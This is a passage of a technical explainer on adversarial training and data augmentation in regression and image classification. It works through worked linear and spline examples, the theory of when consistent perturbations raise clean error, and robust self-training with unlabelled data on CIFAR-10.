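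The paper's appendix states the condition this way. The main text requires only that $x_{\text{ext}}$ itself be an eigenvector, which is not enough. For example, with $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 10, 1)$, $\theta^\star = (-1, 1, 3)$ and one training point $(1,1,1)$, whose label is 3, the standard estimator is $(1,1,1)$ and its clean error is $4 + 0 + 4 = 8$. Adding the point $(0,0,1)$, which is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and also has the label 3, changes the estimator to $(0,0,3)$ and raises the clean error to $1 + 10 = 11$. The null-space projection of the extra point is $(-\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, which is not an eigenvector.

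When none of these conditions holds, the extra points can usually raise test error for some true function. If the augmented data do not constrain some direction $w$ for which $w^\top\Sigma v$ is not zero, then a $\theta^\star$ with a large enough component along $w$, with the right sign, will make the second term outweigh the first.

A single extra point cannot raise the clean error if the missing part of the truth, $\Pi\theta^\star$, is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is at most twice the smallest. The point reduces the clean error by $2(\Pi\theta^\star)^\top\Sigma v - v^\top\Sigma v$. If $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue of $\Pi\theta^\star$, the first term equals $2\lambda\|v\|^2$ and the second is at most $\lambda_{\max}\|v\|^2$. Since $\lambda_{\max} \le 2\lambda$ by assumption, the difference cannot be negative. The same argument covers any number of extra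 points.

Rotating the extra point in the three-parameter example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. There the missing part is $(1,0,0)$, which is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Let the null-space projection of the extra point make an angle $\varphi$ with it, in the plane of the first two coordinates. After augmentation the clean error is

$$\sin^2\varphi\,\big(\sin^2\varphi + \lambda_2\cos^2\varphi\big).$$

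This error exceeds the original value of 1 exactly when $\sin^2\varphi$ lies between $1/(\lambda_2 - 1)$ and 1. With $\lambda_2 = 10$, the extra point lowers the error if it is within about 19.5 degrees of the missing direction, raises it at larger angles below 90 degrees, and has no effect at 90 degrees. The error is largest at about 48 degrees, close to the original choice of 45. As $\lambda_2$ falls, the harmful range narrows, and it disappears at $\lambda_2 = 2$.

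If the missing part is not an eigenvector, an extra point can raise the error even when the eigenvalues differ by only a factor of 2. With $\lambda_2 = 2$ and $\theta^\star = (1.5, -0.5, 1)$, adding $(1,1,0)$ with its correct label of 1 raises the clean error from 2.75 to 3. This increase is small, and large ones need a covariance with much more variance in some directions than in others.

### Why another analysis found a benefit

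Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, studied almost the same problem and concluded that label-preserving extra points help. In their setting, a transformation such as a rotation turns a training input into a new one with the same true output. If part of the new input, $z$, lies outside the span of the training data, it adds information. They prove that for large $n$ and small label noise, adding $z$ with a label inferred from the data lowers the error by about

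$$\frac{2\,(z^\top\theta^\star)^2}{\lambda n},$$

where $\lambda$ is here the strength of a penalty on the length of the parameter vector. Regression with this penalty is called *ridge regression*.

The two papers are consistent because Wu and colleagues measure error as the squared distance between the fitted and true parameters, which equals the clean error only when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the first safe case. In the three-parameter example, where $z = (1,1,0)$ and $z^\top\theta^\star = 1$, adding the extra point reduces their measure of error from 1 to 0.5.

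The ridge penalty does not explain the disagreement. With a penalty of 0.1 and $\lambda_3 = 1$, the extra point still raises the clean error in the example from 1.01 to 2.39.

Wu and colleagues also studied mixup, which averages two training inputs and their labels. The new point lies in the span of the data, so in the noiseless model it doesn't change the minimum-norm interpolant. Under ridge regression it can still reduce the error, because it changes the balance between the data and the penalty.

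Correct extra points often help. In their experiments, they trained nine small networks on MNIST with and without rotated copies of the digits. Adding the copies raised the average accuracy from 98.08% to 98.65%. They use the share of images that a majority of the networks got wrong as a counterpart of bias, and this share fell from 1.52% to 1.08%.

They also tried choosing extra images by their loss, as adversarial training does. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they generated four randomly transformed versions and trained on the one with the highest loss. A wide network reached 97.89% clean accuracy this way, against 97.30% for a standard method that picks transformations at random. Some of the transformations used mixup, which mixes labels, but the gain without it was still 0.45 points. Training on high-loss images is therefore not harmful in itself. But picking the worst of four rotations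 or colour changes is a much weaker and less specialised attack than searching over all small pixel changes, and the extra images probably point in different directions from adversarial ones.

### Augmentation as a change of spectrum

A later account covers random augmentation more generally. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, consider training that draws a fresh random change to each input at every step and keeps the original label. If the changes average to zero, the expected training loss is

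$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 + n\,\theta^\top C\,\theta,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the random changes, averaged over the training points. Random augmentation thus acts as a penalty on parameters that make the prediction sensitive to those changes.

Applied to the three-parameter example, this gives the same answer as before. If $t$ is random with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the expected loss is

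$$(\theta_3 - 1)^2 + s^2(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - \theta_3)^2.$$

Both terms are zero when $\theta_3 = 1$ and $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$, and gradient descent from zero again ends at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$. Random and worst-case perturbations along the same line have the same effect here, however small $s$ is. The earlier MNIST experiments with random noise showed that this is not true of networks.

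Most of the augmentations that Lin and colleagues analyse change the input in every direction, including directions that alter the true output. For these they rescale the coordinates so that the penalty becomes the ordinary squared length. The problem is then ridge regression on inputs whose covariance is approximately

$$C^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,C^{-1/2}$$

instead of $\Sigma$. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are called its *spectrum*, so augmentation has two effects: it adds a ridge penalty and it changes the spectrum. The first protects against fitting label noise, which is no benefit when labels are exact. The second changes the inductive bias and can help or hurt.

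Random masking can either lower or raise test error. It sets each coordinate to zero with probability $\beta$ and scales up the others to compensate. In the earlier two-parameter example, the training point was $(1,2)$ with label 5, and the minimum-norm interpolant was $(1,2)$. Masking adds a penalty proportional to $\theta_1^2 + 4\theta_2^2$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the fitted parameters approach $(2.5, 1.25)$, the interpolant with the smallest penalty. For the true parameters $(3,1)$, with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, this lowers the clean error from 14 to 0.875. If the true parameters were $(1,2)$, which give the same training label, it would raise the clean error from 0 to 7.875.

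When the coordinates are uncorrelated, masking makes all the eigenvalues of the rescaled covariance roughly equal. This resembles the first safe case, in which further consistent points cannot raise the clean error. The error can still be high, though, as the earlier 80% figure for equal eigenvalues shows. Lin and colleagues likewise find that masking reduces the effect of label noise but increases the bias, often by too much in overparameterised regression. Masking irrelevant coordinates more often than relevant ones makes the bias smaller. When relevant coordinates are masked more often, their upper bound on the bias is as large as the error from always predicting zero.

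In this framework, the harm caused by a poor choice of fit is hard to separate from the harm caused by wrong labels. Adding Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ to the training point in the three-parameter example gives the fit $(0, 0, 1/(1+s^2))$. The third parameter, which was correct before, is now too small because noise in the third coordinate changes the true output while the label stays the same. Lin and colleagues note that Wu's group assumed unchanged labels, and say this is why it found only beneficial cases. That explanation is incomplete, because the example's own perturbations leave the true output unchanged and still raise the clean error.

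Lin and colleagues also find that augmentation is often less harmful in classification, where only the sign of the prediction matters. For example, training on doubled inputs with the old labels halves every parameter, which spoils a regression's predictions but doesn't change their signs. In the three-parameter example, augmentation still does harm under this measure, though less. Let the true class of an input be the sign of $x^\top\theta^\star$. Both training labels are then still 1, so the two fits are the same as before. With Gaussian inputs and $\lambda_3 = 1$, the standard estimator misclassifies 25% of test inputs and the augmented estimator about 32%.

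## Why the cost depends on the amount of data and the complexity of the target

The three-parameter example has one training point and one true function, so it cannot show how the increase in clean error changes with the amount of data or the complexity of the true function. To study both, Raghunathan and colleagues used their staircase regression. Most of its inputs lie on a straight line, which a model can learn from a few points, but fitting the perturbed versions of those inputs requires a function with steps.

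### Two versions of the staircase

In the 2019 version, Raghunathan and colleagues place almost all inputs at the whole numbers $0, 1, \dots, s-1$ and a small fraction $\delta$ at a distance $\epsilon < \tfrac12$ to either side. The true function rounds each input to the nearest whole number, and the attacker may move an input only among the three positions around that number, so every perturbation is consistent. The line $f(x) = x$ is right at the whole numbers and wrong by $\epsilon$ at the few inputs beside them, so its clean error is only $\delta\epsilon^2$.

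This version also has the noisy labels and tuned smoothness penalties described earlier. Most of the data came from the first five steps, and each later step was only a twentieth as likely as any one of those five. A small training set therefore contains few points from the upper steps, and the model has to extrapolate. With 40 training points, ordinary training found roughly the straight line, while adversarial training produced a staircase that extrapolated badly. Adding random perturbations had a similar effect.

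The 2020 version removes the noise and the tuning. Inputs are at a whole number or $\epsilon$ above it, and the true function rounds down. The model is the cubic spline that passes through every training point with the least bending, measured by the integral of its squared second derivative. This is linear regression on spline features, so the exact formula for the change in clean error applies. (Strictly, converting bending into Euclidean length requires a penalty on every curve, and straight lines have none. A tiny extra penalty on lines solves this.)

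### How one step changes the whole curve

Raghunathan and colleagues took a staircase with ten steps, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and the training inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and calculated the effect of adding one more point. The standard estimator is the line $f(t) = t$. Adding a point at another whole number leaves the line unchanged, but adding one at 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 raises the clean error sharply, and perturbations near the edge of the data raise it most.

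Working out the least-bending curves shows why. The true value at $t = 9$ is 9.

| Extra input and its label | Slope beyond the data | Prediction at $t = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5, label 0 | 0.96 | 8.8 |
| 2.5, label 2 | 0.45 | 6.3 |
| 3.5, label 3 | 2.57 | 16.9 |
| 4.5, label 4 | −0.18 | 3.2 |

The curve continues in a straight line beyond its last training point, because a straight line needs no bending. With the extra point at 4.5, the curve has to level off after 4, so it slopes slightly downwards beyond the data. With the extra point at 3.5, it has to climb from 3 to 4 in half a unit, so its slope beyond the data is much too steep. The point at 0.5 has almost no effect by the time the curve reaches 4.

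The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ describe the same effect in the terms of the earlier theorem. Each eigenvector is a set of parameters, so it defines a curve, which in this problem is a wave. The eigenvalue is the wave's average squared height for a fixed amount of bending. A low-frequency wave can be tall with little bending, so its eigenvalue is large. For a sine wave of fixed height, doubling the frequency multiplies the bending by 16, so the eigenvalue falls to roughly a sixteenth.

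The difference between the staircase and the straight line is a rapid zigzag, so the standard estimator mainly misses the fast waves in the true function. An extra point beside a training point could be fitted with fast waves alone, but the least-bending rule also uses slow waves because they bend little, and these change the curve far from the new point. In the three-parameter example, the first coordinate corresponds to a fast wave and the second, where errors counted more, to a slow one.

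Raghunathan and colleagues demonstrate this with training points at 0 and 1. An extra input at 1.5 has both a fast and a slow component. An input at 5 is almost entirely slow and nearly perpendicular to the part of the target that the original fit misses, so adding it changes little.

They compare this with images, where they say adversarial training makes networks fit high-frequency components at the expense of low-frequency ones. But the original finding, reported by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, is that adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust to corruptions concentrated in high frequencies (fine patterns of pixels) and less robust to corruptions in low frequencies. Augmentation with Gaussian noise had the same effect. A network that relied less on fine patterns would behave this way, so the finding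 suggests, if anything, the opposite of their description.

Frequency also has a different meaning in the two settings. In the spline problem, it is how quickly the output changes as the input moves, whereas in an image it describes the pattern within a single input. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) also found that the frequencies to which a vision model is sensitive depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. The image results are therefore weak evidence for the spline mechanism.

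### A cost that grows with the number of steps

Theorem 3 of the 2020 paper shows that the harm can become arbitrarily large. It concerns a family of staircases with $s$ steps and a training set whose size grows in proportion to $s$. The lower half of the staircase has probability $1 - c/s$ and the upper half $c/s$, for a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. An input is perturbed with probability of about $1/s^8$. The augmented estimator has to be flat on the whole interval from each sampled step to $\epsilon$ above it. Then

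$$\frac{\text{clean error}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})}{\text{clean error}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})} = \Omega(s^2),$$

which means that the ratio grows at least as fast as a constant times $s^2$.

For the numerator, consider training sets with no points from the upper half. Their probability is $(1-c/s)^n$, which stays above a positive constant as $s$ grows. The augmented estimator is flat at the highest step it has seen, and the least-bending rule keeps it flat from there on. On the $k$-th step of the upper half it is too low by at least $k$. Averaging the squared errors gives at least

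$$\frac{c}{s}\cdot\frac{(s+1)(s+2)}{12},$$

which grows like $cs/12$. (The paper prints a slightly different sum of the same order.) With $c = \tfrac12$ and as many training points as steps, the lower bound on the clean error, including the probability of such a training set, is about 2.6 for 100 steps and 25 for 1,000.

The denominator is small because the training set usually contains no perturbed inputs, in which case the standard estimator is the straight line and has almost no clean error. The chance that the training set contains a perturbed input is of order $1/s^7$, and the squared error of a cubic curve is then at most of order $s^6$, so this case adds at most a term of order $1/s$. Dividing $s$ by $1/s$ gives the $s^2$.

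The theorem depends on very particular proportions. With ten steps, only about one test input in 100 million is perturbed, so ignoring the steps adds almost nothing to the straight line's error. The theorem is also a poor model of the trade-off on CIFAR-10, because adversarial training in this family makes both clean and robust error worse. The line is nearly robust, since an attacker can make it wrong by only $\epsilon$, and its robust error stays below about ¼. The augmented estimator's robust error is at least as large as its clean error and grows with $s$. The 2019 simulations are closer to CIFAR-10 because adversarial training lowered the robust error at every sample size.

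### Why the true function has to be complex

A large increase in clean error is possible only if the true function is more complex than the standard fit. Proposition 1 of the 2020 paper puts this as

$$\text{clean error}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}) - \text{clean error}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) > c \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \|\theta^\star\|^2 - \|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}\|^2 > \gamma c,$$

where $c$ is now any positive amount, and $\gamma > 0$ depends on the training data, the extra data and $\Sigma$. Complexity here means squared parameter length, which for splines is the amount of bending.

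There is a shorter proof than the one in the paper. As before, let $v$ be the part of the truth that the extra points supply and $w$ the part that is still missing. The increase is $-v^\top\Sigma v - 2w^\top\Sigma v$, which is at most $2|w^\top\Sigma v|$. Since $v$ and $w$ are orthogonal,

$$2|w^\top\Sigma v| \;\le\; (\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})\,\|v\|\,\|w\| \;\le\; \tfrac12(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})\,\big(\|v\|^2+\|w\|^2\big),$$

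and $\|v\|^2 + \|w\|^2$ is exactly $\|\theta^\star\|^2 - \|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}\|^2$. So $\gamma = 2/(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})$ always works. In the three-parameter example, with $\lambda_3$ between 1 and 10, the difference in squared length is 1, which allows an increase of up to 4.5. The actual increase was 1.75.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. When the second parameter in that example was 0.5 instead of 0, the true vector was longer, but the extra point lowered the clean error.

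Other measures of complexity give similar results. Raghunathan and colleagues give an example that uses the fit with the smallest sum of absolute parameter values, which tends to have many zeros. The true vector is $(1,1,1)$, and the training input is $(1.5, 1, 0)$ with label 2.5. The standard fit is $(\tfrac53, 0, 0)$. Adding the correctly labelled input $(0, 1, 1.5)$ changes it to $(0, 2.5, 0)$. At a third input, $(1.5, 0, 1)$, the prediction falls from the correct 2.5 to 0. If this third input is much more common than the added one, the clean error rises.

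A flat staircase, whose true function is zero everywhere, is the opposite case. In the 2019 simulations, adversarial training had lower clean error than standard training on it at every sample size. Raghunathan and colleagues use this case to explain results on MNIST, where adversarial training against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) also helped. In their plot, the benefit is about 6 percentage points with the smallest training sets, of a hundred or so digits, and nearly zero with the full set of 60,000.

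But the flat staircase shows a benefit only with label noise. Training on several versions of each input reduces the effect of a wrong label, and without noise both methods find the zero function immediately. If MNIST has too little label noise for this, the better analogy is a noiseless problem in which the extra points happen to supply the right directions, as in the example with a second parameter of 0.5.

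### More labelled data

If the perturbations are consistent and the model can represent the true function, the cost disappears with unlimited data. The true function's loss is the same with and without an attack. Any other function has at least as high a loss on ordinary inputs, and an attack cannot lower that loss. Ordinary and adversarial training therefore have the same best solution. In the noiseless linear model, the cost reaches zero sooner, once the training inputs span the whole space.

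In the 2019 plot of the staircase simulations, the clean error of adversarial training is up to about 0.025 higher than that of standard training when the training set is small. The difference shrinks as the training set grows and eventually becomes negative, because adversarial training also fits perturbed positions that the training set does not contain. At 25,000 points, both methods are accurate and adversarial training is slightly better.

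To find out whether networks behave in the same way, Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of between 1,250 and all 50,000 images, with attacks of 1 to 4 brightness levels. The plotted cost in clean accuracy falls from as much as about 8 percentage points to much smaller values as the training set grows. For the full dataset, the 2020 paper gives exact figures, averaged over two runs:

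| Training on all 50,000 images | Clean accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.63% | |
| Adversarial, 1 level | 94.15% | 0.48 points |
| Adversarial, 2 levels | 92.69% | 1.94 points |

Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolated from the trend that the gap should close with more data. This was a conjecture, since the experiment ended at 50,000 images and the gap could still level off above zero. Some narrowing is expected anyway, because both error rates fall with more data. At 2 levels the gap is still large in relative terms, since the adversarially trained network makes 36% more errors on the full dataset. The gap was also four times as large when the attack was twice as large, whereas the size of a consistent perturbation does not affect the minimum-norm interpolant.

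With very little data, the trend reverses. On about 100 images, adversarial training could be slightly more accurate than ordinary training. According to the paper, its staircase does not capture this reversal.

### When more data widens the gap

Other theoretical work found that more data can increase the cost. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2021) study two overlapping classes. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each coordinate of the input $x$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker may shift every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. The loss is $-y\,x^\top\theta$, and each weight in $\theta$ must lie between $-W$ and $W$.

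Let $u$ be the average of $y$ times one coordinate over the training set. Adversarial training sets that coordinate's weight $\theta_j$ to maximise $u\theta_j - \epsilon|\theta_j|$. The best weight is $W$ if $u > \epsilon$, $-W$ if $u < -\epsilon$, and zero in between. As the training set grows, $u$ approaches $\mu$. If $\epsilon < \mu$, the weight ends at $W$, as in ordinary training. If $\epsilon > \mu$, it ends at zero, and the model ignores a useful coordinate. A small training set can do better because $u$ sometimes exceeds $\epsilon$ by luck. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 2$, $W = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, the expected test loss is −0.30 after one example and −0.32 after two, but −0.16 after 16 and −0.006 after 100.

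Chen and colleagues analyse the gap between the test losses of adversarial and ordinary training. As the amount of training data grows, the gap widens and then shrinks to zero if the adversary is weak, with $\epsilon < \mu$, but keeps widening if the adversary is strong. Min and colleagues analyse the test loss of the adversarially trained model itself and describe three regimes. More data lowers this loss against a weak adversary and, after a possible short initial stage, raises it against a strong one. In a middle regime, with $\epsilon$ slightly below $\mu$, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again as data is added.

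Parts of these theorems do not follow from the training rule as stated. Chen and colleagues give the limit of the gap against a strong adversary as $2\mu W$ per coordinate, which would require a weight of $-W$. But a weight of zero has a lower adversarial training loss and gives a limit of $\mu W$. There is also no middle regime, because for any $\epsilon < \mu$, more data makes $u > \epsilon$ more likely and $u < -\epsilon$ less likely, so the test loss always falls. The weak-adversary pattern for the gap still holds. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and the other values as before, the gap is about 0.01 after one example, 0.11 after 16 and 0.06 after 36.

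Min and colleagues found separate evidence for a middle regime in simulations with a one-dimensional threshold classifier, where $\mu = \sigma = 1$ and the loss counts misclassifications. The error rose and then fell for $\epsilon$ between 0.7 and 1.

They also prove a clear case of harm in a second model, where each column of inputs has a positive point at height $\mu$ and a negative one at $-\mu$. The classifier's boundary can have a different height in each column, and it stays at zero where there are no data. To protect a positive training point from vertical shifts of up to $\epsilon$, the boundary must drop to $\mu - \epsilon$. If $\epsilon > 2\mu$, this is below the negative point in the same column, so the classifier gets that point wrong. Columns without training data have no errors, so every newly sampled column adds one.

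These strong adversaries use norm-ball perturbations large enough to move an input into a region typical of the other class, so the argument that the cost must vanish does not apply. Raghunathan and colleagues allow only consistent perturbations, which excludes this regime. Min and colleagues note that attacks in practice are usually no stronger than the signal.

Label noise also makes a difference in regression. Both papers simulate $y = x + e$ with one parameter and Gaussian noise $e$. For Gaussian inputs, Min and colleagues find that more data lowers the adversarially trained model's error when $\epsilon$ is below a threshold, which lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and raises the error when $\epsilon$ is above it. For whole-number inputs averaging 6 (a Poisson variable plus 1), the threshold is between 4 and 7. Yet Chen and colleagues find that for Gaussian inputs more data widens the gap even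 at $\epsilon = 0.05$.

The two findings are compatible because the error of adversarial training can fall while the error of ordinary training falls faster, so the gap (the first error minus the second) grows. The gap starts at minus infinity, because with one noisy training point the expected error is infinite for ordinary training and finite for adversarial training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap then grows because the inputs become more crowded. A simpler reason is that the gap has to end above zero, since with noisy labels a norm-ball attack of any size keeps the fitted slope below the true one, however much data there is.

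The weak-adversary result may be a better guide to CIFAR-10 than the staircase. A gap that starts near zero, widens and then shrinks would fit both the slight advantage of adversarial training on 100 images and its shrinking disadvantage from 1,250 images upwards. The 100-image result is weak evidence, though, because any two classifiers trained on so few photographs are inaccurate, so their accuracies can't differ much.

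## Removing the cost with unlabelled data

More labelled data shrinks the cost, but labels are expensive. In the linear model, unlabelled inputs are enough to remove the cost. The harm comes from a minimum-norm rule that ignores $\Sigma$, and $\Sigma$ depends only on the inputs, so it can be estimated from plenty of unlabelled ones. Raghunathan and colleagues showed in 2020 that *robust self-training* uses unlabelled inputs in the right way. Three groups had proposed the method in 2019 to make networks more robust, including Carmon and colleagues in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

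### Four losses

Robust self-training starts with ordinary training on the labelled data. The resulting model then predicts labels for the unlabelled inputs, and these predictions are called *pseudo-labels*. Finally, a new model trains on both sets of inputs and minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

| | Original inputs | Worst perturbed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled inputs | distance from the true label | distance from the true label |
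| Unlabelled inputs | distance from the pseudo-label | distance from the pseudo-label |

In noiseless linear regression, the true parameter vector $\theta^\star$ fits every label, and no consistent perturbation changes its predictions. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore turn three of the four losses into strict conditions. The new model must fit the labels exactly, and no allowed perturbation of any input, labelled or unlabelled, may change its prediction. The pseudo-labels can be wrong, so the model only has to match them on the original unlabelled inputs as closely as these conditions allow.

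With unlimited unlabelled inputs, the average squared distance from the pseudo-labels has the same form as the clean error, with $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ in place of $\theta^\star$. The linear version of robust self-training is then

$$\hat\theta_{\text{rst}} = \arg\min_\theta\; (\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad X\theta = y \;\text{ and }\; \delta^\top\theta = 0 \text{ for every allowed } \delta.$$

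The estimator is as close as possible to the standard estimator, with closeness measured by the difference in their predictions. Where possible, the two differ only in directions where changing the parameters has little effect on predictions for typical inputs.

The paper gives an algorithm for this that resembles adversarial training. It searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that changes the current model's predictions, adds the condition $\delta^\top\theta = 0$, and solves the problem again. Each new $\delta$ is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so the search ends after at most $d$ rounds, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

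### Why the clean error cannot rise

Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper makes two claims:

$$\text{clean error}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) \le \text{clean error}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}), \qquad \text{robust error}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) = \text{clean error}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}).$$

The paper proves the first claim with several lines of algebra, but it is really a statement about projection. Let $C$ be the set of all parameter vectors that satisfy the conditions. Because the conditions are linear equations, $C$ is flat, like a line or a plane, and it contains $\theta^\star$. Robust self-training picks the point of $C$ nearest to $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$. In ordinary geometry, the shortest path from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle. The same is true when $\Sigma$ defines distances, except that two vectors $a$ and $b$ are now at a right angle when $a^\top\Sigma b = 0$. The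 vector from $\theta^\star$ to $\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}$ lies inside $C$, so

$$(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}-\theta^\star)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) = 0.$$

The three vectors $\theta^\star$, $\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}$ and $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ therefore form a right-angled triangle. The squared distance of an estimator from $\theta^\star$ is its clean error, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

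$$\text{clean error}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) = \text{clean error}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) + (\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}).$$

The last term is never negative, which proves the claim. It is also the exact size of the improvement, and equals the squared distance the estimator moved.

The claim about robust error follows because, under these conditions, changing $x$ to $x+\delta$ changes neither the model's prediction nor the true output. The error is therefore the same as on the original input.

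### The three-parameter example again

In the earlier example with $\theta^\star = (1,0,1)$, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, the conditions fix the third parameter at 1 and the sum of the first two at 1. Adversarial training divided this sum equally. Robust self-training instead stays close to the standard estimator, $(0,0,1)$, by minimising $\theta_1^2 + 10\,\theta_2^2$, which gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{rst}} = \left(\tfrac{10}{11},\; \tfrac{1}{11},\; 1\right).$$

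| | Standard | Augmented | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 1 | 2.75 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |
| Robust error | about 3.60 | 2.75 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |

The estimator moved a squared distance of $\tfrac{100}{121} + 10\cdot\tfrac{1}{121} = \tfrac{10}{11}$, which equals the fall in clean error. For other values of $\lambda_2$, robust self-training has a clean error of $1/(1+\lambda_2)$, so it becomes more accurate as $\lambda_2$ grows, even though a large $\lambda_2$ made adversarial training harmful.

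The theorem compares robust self-training only with the model that supplied the pseudo-labels. In the variant with a second parameter of 0.5, adversarial training lowered the clean error from 3.5 to 0.69, but robust self-training lowers it only to 1.45 because it stays closer to the standard estimator, which is poor here. The theorem also holds for pseudo-labels from any other model that fits the labelled data exactly. If the augmented estimator supplies the pseudo-labels in this example, robust self-training returns that estimator unchanged, with its error of 0.69.

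Robust self-training also reduces the error in the staircase regression. Suppose the standard estimator is the straight line, and a fraction $q$ of inputs lie $\epsilon$ above a whole number. Robust self-training must give one prediction for both positions on a step. On a step without labelled points, the value that best matches the line is $q\epsilon$ too high. The squared error there is $q^2\epsilon^2$, compared with an average of $q\epsilon^2$ for the line. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$, the clean error on such steps falls from 0.0025 to 0.000025, and the robust error falls from 0.25 to the same value.

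### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that $\Sigma$ is known exactly, but in the three-parameter example a rough estimate is enough. If the estimated ratio of $\lambda_2$ to $\lambda_1$ is $r$ instead of 10, the clean error is $11/(1+r)^2$, which stays below 1 as long as $r$ is above about 2.3. Unlabelled inputs from the wrong source can make the clean error much larger. If they came from a distribution with the two variances swapped, the estimator would be $(\tfrac{1}{11}, \tfrac{10}{11}, 1)$, with a clean error of about 9.1.

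The labelled inputs are not enough for the estimate. All vectors that fit the labels make the same predictions on the labelled inputs, so a covariance matrix calculated from those inputs alone puts every such vector at distance zero from the standard estimator. The unlabelled inputs therefore have to cover directions that the labelled ones miss.

The model must also be invariant on the whole population of inputs. If it is invariant only on the labelled inputs, the projection argument still works and the clean error still cannot rise, but an attacker may succeed on other inputs.

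The argument fails when labels are noisy, because $\theta^\star$ no longer fits the training labels and so no longer lies in $C$. Suppose the label in the example has a random error of variance $\sigma^2$. Apart from a term that both estimators share, the average clean error is then 1 for the standard estimator and $\tfrac{1}{11} + \tfrac{10}{11}\sigma^2$ for robust self-training, so robust self-training is worse if $\sigma^2$ is above 1.

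Perturbations that change the true output have the same effect. If the attacker could add multiples of $(1,1,1)$ instead of $(1,1,-1)$, invariance would force the first two parameters to add up to $-1$, and the clean error of robust self-training would be about 3.7.

### The CIFAR-10 results of 2020

Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, which Carmon's group had taken from a large collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. They combined it with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that Zhang's group had introduced in 2019. TRADES trains on the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how much an attack changes the predicted class probabilities. These are the results for attacks of up to 8 brightness levels:

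| Training | Unlabelled images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 0.8% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial | no | 45.8% | 87.3% |
| TRADES | no | 55.4% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 0.3% | 96.4% |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 56.5% | 83.2% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | yes | 58.5% | 91.8% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 63.1% | 89.7% |

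Robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over each supervised robust method, but its clean accuracy of 91.8% is still below the 95.2% of ordinary training. The theorem's guarantee therefore did not hold for this network and attack. The drop in clean accuracy shrank from 7.9 points to 3.4, or to 4.6 compared with ordinary self-training, which used the same unlabelled images. (The adversarial training figures are identical to those Mądry's group published in 2017, so they probably did not come from a new run.) The theorem also predicts equal robust and clean accuracy, but they differ by 33 points. The proof assumes exact invariance, and the network was far from invariant on new images.

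The two partial methods show what each loss on unlabelled images contributes. Robust consistency training penalises changes in prediction under attack but does not use pseudo-labels from an ordinary model. Its clean accuracy is the lowest in the table. This fits the linear theory, in which, if invariance is imposed without pseudo-labels, the old inductive bias still determines which of the remaining fits is selected. Ordinary self-training uses pseudo-labels without any attack and raises clean accuracy by 1.2 points. The linear theory cannot explain this gain, because the standard estimator already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, so retraining on them would not change it. Theorem 2 may therefore not explain all of the benefit of robust self-training in networks.

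With weaker attacks, robust self-training did reach the clean accuracy of ordinary training. On the smaller network from the experiments with subsets of CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 95.58% with attacks of 1 level and 95.15% with attacks of 2 levels, compared with 94.63% for ordinary training. It beat ordinary training at every size of labelled training set that the group tried. Compared with adversarial training alone, it also raised robust accuracy from 85.59% to 88.74% with attacks of 1 level and from 77.87% to 83.50% with attacks of 2 levels.

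This is the best evidence that the theorem's prediction can hold in a network, but the comparison favours robust self-training because the ordinary network used no unlabelled images. If unlabelled images had raised its accuracy by 1.2 points, as they did for the larger network, it would have reached about 95.8%, slightly more than either robust result.

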